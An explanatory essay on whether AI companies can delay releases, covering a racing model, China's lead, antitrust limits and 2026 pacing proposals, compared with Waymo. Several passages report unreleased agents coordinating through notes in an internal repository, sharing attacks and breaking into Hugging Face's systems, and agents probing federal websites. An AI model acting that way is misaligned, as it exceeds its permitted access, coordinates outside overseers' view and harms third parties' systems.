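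Evidence did sometimes change the schedule, as it is supposed to at Waymo. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of test results, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of what the model could do. Both companies set their own conditions for going ahead, much as Waymo's Safety Board does. In California, Waymo also answers to a regulator, which explained its freeway ban and what would end the ban. Anthropic says it received no such explanation for the order against Fable.

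The delays were also too short to show in the release schedule. Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6, which is OpenAI's median interval between releases, even though the company had stopped some of its training and spent extra weeks on safety.

### In use inside the company

When Waymo holds back a new version of its software, that version doesn't carry passengers. But an AI company's staff can still use a withheld model to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic was keeping for internal use only. The public may therefore know little about the most capable models in use.

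Internal use has its own dangers. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents struggling with a test began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. The agents later shared partly working attacks and divided up tasks.

OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, and it believes the safeguards customers get would have prevented the attack. The version inside the company was therefore more dangerous than the one on sale. Keeping a model inside the company for longer allows more time for testing, but also for this kind of accident.

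OpenAI now requires a new model to pass an alignment evaluation, a check on whether it behaves as intended, before staff can use it, and it monitors everything Astra does with tools. The government's framework reportedly also limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review. That would close part of the gap, but for a month at most and only once the model is nearly ready to launch. The agents in the Hugging Face case had started coordinating about two months before the break-in.

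## Would rival companies and China allow a slower pace?

A leading American AI company could hold back a finished model for a month and still be ahead of China. A wait as long as Waymo's would be several times longer than its lead. Competition among American companies allows even less delay, because they are rarely more than a few months apart and antitrust law discourages them from agreeing to wait together.

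### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the usual argument about competition into a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

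A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this value exceeds 1, they choose full safety.

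The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, meaning that capability varies twice as much as the boost a team gets from dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows about capability | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about itself | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
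| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The race here is more dangerous with more teams and safer with less enmity between them. However, extra teams can lower the risk if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that had to gamble. More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry.

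When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to set its own safety more than Δ below the leader's. Overtaking isn't worth the added danger as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.25, the leader can therefore keep a quarter of full safety at *e* = 1 and half at *e* = 0.5.

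Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made much the same point about China in September 2026. He wrote that a slowdown among democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies hold, because Chinese projects would pull ahead of anyone who waited longer than that (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

The percentages in the table aren't forecasts. The model assumes that the race ends once someone wins, while the top place among language models keeps changing hands and the companies that lose it stay in business. It also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, but Cruise's crash ended Cruise and left Waymo with one fewer competitor, so a robotaxi company has a selfish reason to be careful. The model fits best in the case it was designed for, a race to build a system so powerful that the first success or failure settles everything.

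### A lead of about four months

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In Epoch's data for the spring, the top Chinese model, open or closed, was Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, so the lag is a reasonable stand-in for America's lead over China.

A 30-day delay would use up a quarter of a four-month lead. Waymo took 22 months to get from paid rides with safety drivers, in December 2018, to driverless rides for the public, in October 2020. A delay that long would be five and a half times the length of the lead.

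A four-month estimate of the gap may be too low. Epoch puts the average gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on April 20, 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) overlaps its interval for GPT-5.5 (155 to 166). Amodei said American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

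| Lead over China | Share used by 30 days | Share used by six weeks | Waymo's 22 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 25% | 34% | 5.5 times the lead |
| Six months | 16% | 23% | 3.7 times the lead |
| Twelve months | 8% | 12% | 1.8 times the lead |

Even the most generous estimate rules out a 22-month wait if Chinese developers keep up their speed. All of them allow a month.

These figures equate a delay in releasing a model with a delay in building one. A company that keeps a finished model in testing while continuing its research loses customers, but it doesn't fall behind in what it can build. For national security, the government could have early access to the withheld model, as it already does under the voluntary framework. Chinese companies would catch up with the models American companies have released, but not with those still in testing. The China argument is therefore much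 stronger against pausing research than against testing a finished model for longer. The drawback of longer testing is that the most capable systems would spend more time inside the companies, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) also doubts that a lead in models matters as much as people assume. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it would have to last, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. These are fair questions, because a few months' lead in finding software flaws could be valuable if defenders used the time to patch them, but it is hard to see how the same lead in writing contracts would threaten anyone.

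### Do followers keep moving while the leader waits?

The calculation also assumes that followers improve just as fast when the leader releases nothing. If *L* is the lead, *d* is the delay and *v* is the followers' speed during the delay as a fraction of their usual speed, the remaining lead is *L* − *vd*. A one-month delay therefore cuts a four-month lead to three months if followers keep their usual speed, and to three and a half months if they slow to half that speed.

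Developers that trail the leader learn from its releases. Each release shows them what is possible, and they can train their own models on the released model's answers. This method, called distillation, requires access to the model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has an interest in blaming copying for its rivals' progress, and its accusation doesn't establish how much the copying helped.

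Two cases in which a developer held back a model suggest that its followers keep going. Two graduates built their own GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full version, helped by what OpenAI had published about its method. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public, OpenAI had a model that it said surpassed Anthropic's best. OpenAI's progress is poor evidence about the Chinese companies, because OpenAI has far more computing power than any distiller needs, but it shows that an American leader that waits has to worry about other American companies first.

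A four-month lead would last through a 22-month wait only if followers slowed to less than 18 percent of their usual speed. That seems very unlikely when they can keep learning from each other and from every model already on sale. A 12-month lead would last if they slowed to just over half speed, which is at least conceivable if they depend heavily on distillation.

Washington can also reduce *v* by restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. Amodei's answer to the China objection relies partly on this. According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. In the racing model, export controls increase the lead, Δ, but they may also increase the enmity, *e*. The leader's safety depends on the ratio between the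 two, so a policy that doubled both would not make the leader safer.

### Chinese robotaxis

The China argument is also popular among people who want robotaxis to expand faster. In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the Senate Commerce Committee that the United States was in a global race with Chinese self-driving companies. At the same hearing, a Tesla executive, Lars Moravy, warned that China would shape the technology and its standards if America didn't lead. Both companies wanted national rules to replace differing state rules. Each manufacturer can put up to 2,500 vehicles a year on the road that don't meet federal design rules, such as those written for cars with a steering wheel. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from that winter, would raise the limit to 90,000.

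Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, thought the argument conflicted with Waymo's choice of supplier, because the company's newest robotaxi is based on a vehicle from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. Waymo installs its driving system in the United States, so buying the vehicles doesn't give China Waymo's software, but it does weaken the idea that two separate national industries are racing each other.

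The Chinese companies are real competitors. Baidu's Apollo Go passed 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, about six months after Waymo reached the same number. Pony.ai ended 2025 with more than 1,100 robotaxis and planned to have over 3,000 by the end of 2026. WeRide won permission in autumn 2025 to run a commercial driverless service in Abu Dhabi.

Chinese authorities had let robotaxi companies grow in stages, much as California had. In April 2022 Beijing allowed Baidu and Pony.ai to carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, as long as a safety worker sat beside it. The following year it let them remove that worker too, in one suburban district. When Wuhan and Chongqing approved Baidu's first paid driverless rides in August 2022, each city started with five cars, which could run only in the daytime and within a limited district. Chinese regulators were setting these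 limits while American companies were citing China as a reason to hurry.

Chinese competition didn't force Waymo to rush, partly because robotaxi companies compete for riders locally. A ride in Wuhan doesn't take a passenger away from Waymo in Phoenix. The US government also closed the American market with a January 2025 rule that bans Chinese software in connected cars starting with the 2027 model year. American language model developers have no such protection. Anyone in Phoenix can download a Chinese open-weight model the day it comes out, so a developer that waits can lose customers at home as well as abroad.

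### Calls to slow down together

The oldest proposal for a joint pause came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks, called on all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks the obvious reason is that no company could be confident that the others would follow.

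Anthropic discussed a slowdown in a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI designing its own successor without human help. It said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wouldn't do so alone, because a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a way to decide what to do with the time. It also warned that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up.

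An open letter by employees of the leading companies, titled "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July. On September 12, days after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, Amodei (2026) published a plan titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for acting now: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

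Amodei thought the 2023 proposal had come too early. Models at that time couldn't deceive people or carry out attacks in any serious way, so researchers would have learned little by studying them. He considered current models a "gold mine of insight" and thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom uses the same reasoning to argue for a pause once the dangerous system exists, but Amodei wants to start before then.

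The plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them.

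The other leading companies replied within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work. Altman also said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

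None of the replies gave a date, a length of delay or a capability level at which a company would stop. Amodei stressed that pacing didn't mean halting training and that progress would "still seem fast".

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. This is a good reason to distrust a pace Anthropic sets for others, but a weaker objection to the evaluators, who would watch Anthropic as closely as they would any other company.

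The evaluators could also make the race more dangerous, because in the racing model more information has that effect. Whether they do probably depends on what they share. Reporting that a company has skipped its safety tests helps to enforce an agreement, but reporting that it is two weeks from a breakthrough gives its rivals a reason to skip their own tests.

### Objections from Washington

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, answered Amodei the same day. He and others argued that a slowdown would let adversaries without the same scruples catch up. He also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

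The dare does not address the companies' stated reason for wanting to act together, which is that a company that slows down alone mainly gives up its place to a rival. But it does identify a fair test of sincerity. Anthropic had enough money to hold back a model for a month or two, and if a developer never accepts even a delay it can afford, people have little reason to believe it would accept an expensive one.

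Trump rejected a slowdown two weeks later. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that he told reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His claim of a large lead weakens his argument against slowing down. In the racing model, a team with a large lead is best able to take precautions, so if America leads by a lot, it has time to wait.

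On September 29 the White House produced a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump called it "morally binding". It asks for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws, but it leaves each company to police itself. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

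Waymo's experience with California's DMV is less discouraging than opponents of stronger rules suggest when they warn against creating "a DMV for AI". When the DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways, it also told the company what it had to prove to return. The DMV's rules apply to every robotaxi company in the state, so a company waiting for a permit knows that its competitors have to wait for theirs. The AI companies say they lack this assurance. The analogy doesn't extend to China, because no American agency could stop a developer there from putting a model online.

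### Could the companies legally agree to wait?

Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking American antitrust law, whatever their motive. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they automatically condemn some kinds, such as agreements among competitors to limit output, which a joint pause in AI releases would closely resemble.

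Courts may not accept safety as an excuse. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. A court might treat catastrophic risks to people outside the market differently, but a company would have to spend years in litigation to find out and could owe three times the damages if it lost.

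The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak, because rivals may continue |
| Each company signs separately with a shared auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work | Stronger, if the auditor is trusted |
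| The companies sign a formal agreement with each other | High | Strongest, if they can check compliance |
| Congress requires the pause | Largely none | Strong within the United States |

The commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that would make a pause work are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement. Felstead therefore regards a law as the cleanest solution, although in June he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one. A law would restrict AI developers in the way that California's permits restrict robotaxi companies.

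Even public statements of support carried some legal risk. On September 18, six days after the exchange between the chief executives, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs will have to show that several people who publicly endorsed an essay had agreed on something, which looks difficult because none of them named a delay. But the suit supports Felstead's point that lawyers have reason to be nervous.

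Amodei had asked for government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Altman said OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption or new legislation before working on safety. He was right about OpenAI's own models, since the law doesn't stop a company from delaying its releases on its own.

### Checking on China

According to Anthropic's June essay, a meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to confirm that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what starts and ends the pause.

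Amodei described three possible agreements with China, from easiest to hardest. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as building biological weapons. They could agree to test models for cyber and biological risks before release, perhaps through an international standards body. Or they could set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

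A limit on AI training would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because satellites can photograph missile silos, but a data center looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or serving an old one. A cap on AI self-improvement would be even harder to check, since the relevant evidence would be in a company's research software.

A release is much easier to verify than a training run, because everyone can see when a model goes on sale. An agreement between the two countries to test each new model for, say, 60 days before release might therefore be enforceable even though a training pause is not. The agreement would do little about models that a company or an army keeps for itself, and it would need to cover open-weight models, which China's developers favor.

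The American and Chinese governments have made a modest start on cooperating over AI safety. Berkowitz wrote in mid-September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. Later that month, Condon reported that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. The White House also took steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents, a move Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline requires neither side to slow down, but in the racing model, anything that lowers enmity leads the front-runner to take more safety precautions for a given lead.

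### Did anyone then delay a release?

The September statements did not visibly delay any flagship model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released at least one within ten weeks of September 12, and Anthropic and OpenAI kept roughly to their usual intervals. However, Anthropic postponed some product launches to strengthen safeguards, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026).

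The companies delayed training instead. OpenAI paused work on its latest models on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal websites. It was the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. The September pause was a response to particular failures rather than to Amodei's plan.

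Anthropic's delay came closer to the plan. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by then. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a third of the lead over China in the table above if the company's other research had stopped too, but that research has continued.

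Anthropic is also giving up less than it seems. METR, which studied the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic could lose six weeks of a year and still make 77 percent more progress than it would have in a full year at its old pace. Amodei said progress would still seem fast, and if anything he understated it.

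Anthropic will also try out a rule of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei would like a law to require 60 to 90 days at first, as reported in InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Anthropic's waiting period nearly reverses Waymo's order of release, in which employees ride in a new service before the public does. It restricts the company's own researchers and doesn't by itself delay sales.

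The two-week waiting period prevents a model from starting work on its successor as soon as it is finished, and gives people some time to study the model first. Robotaxis don't pose this danger, since a Waymo car doesn't design the next one. The period is also short enough that Anthropic loses little by waiting, which may be why it could adopt the rule alone.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also says that competition drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Neither company has offered to stop while the other continues. Investors, at least, didn't object to Anthropic's six-week delay. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose nearly 16 percent on the day of the announcement.
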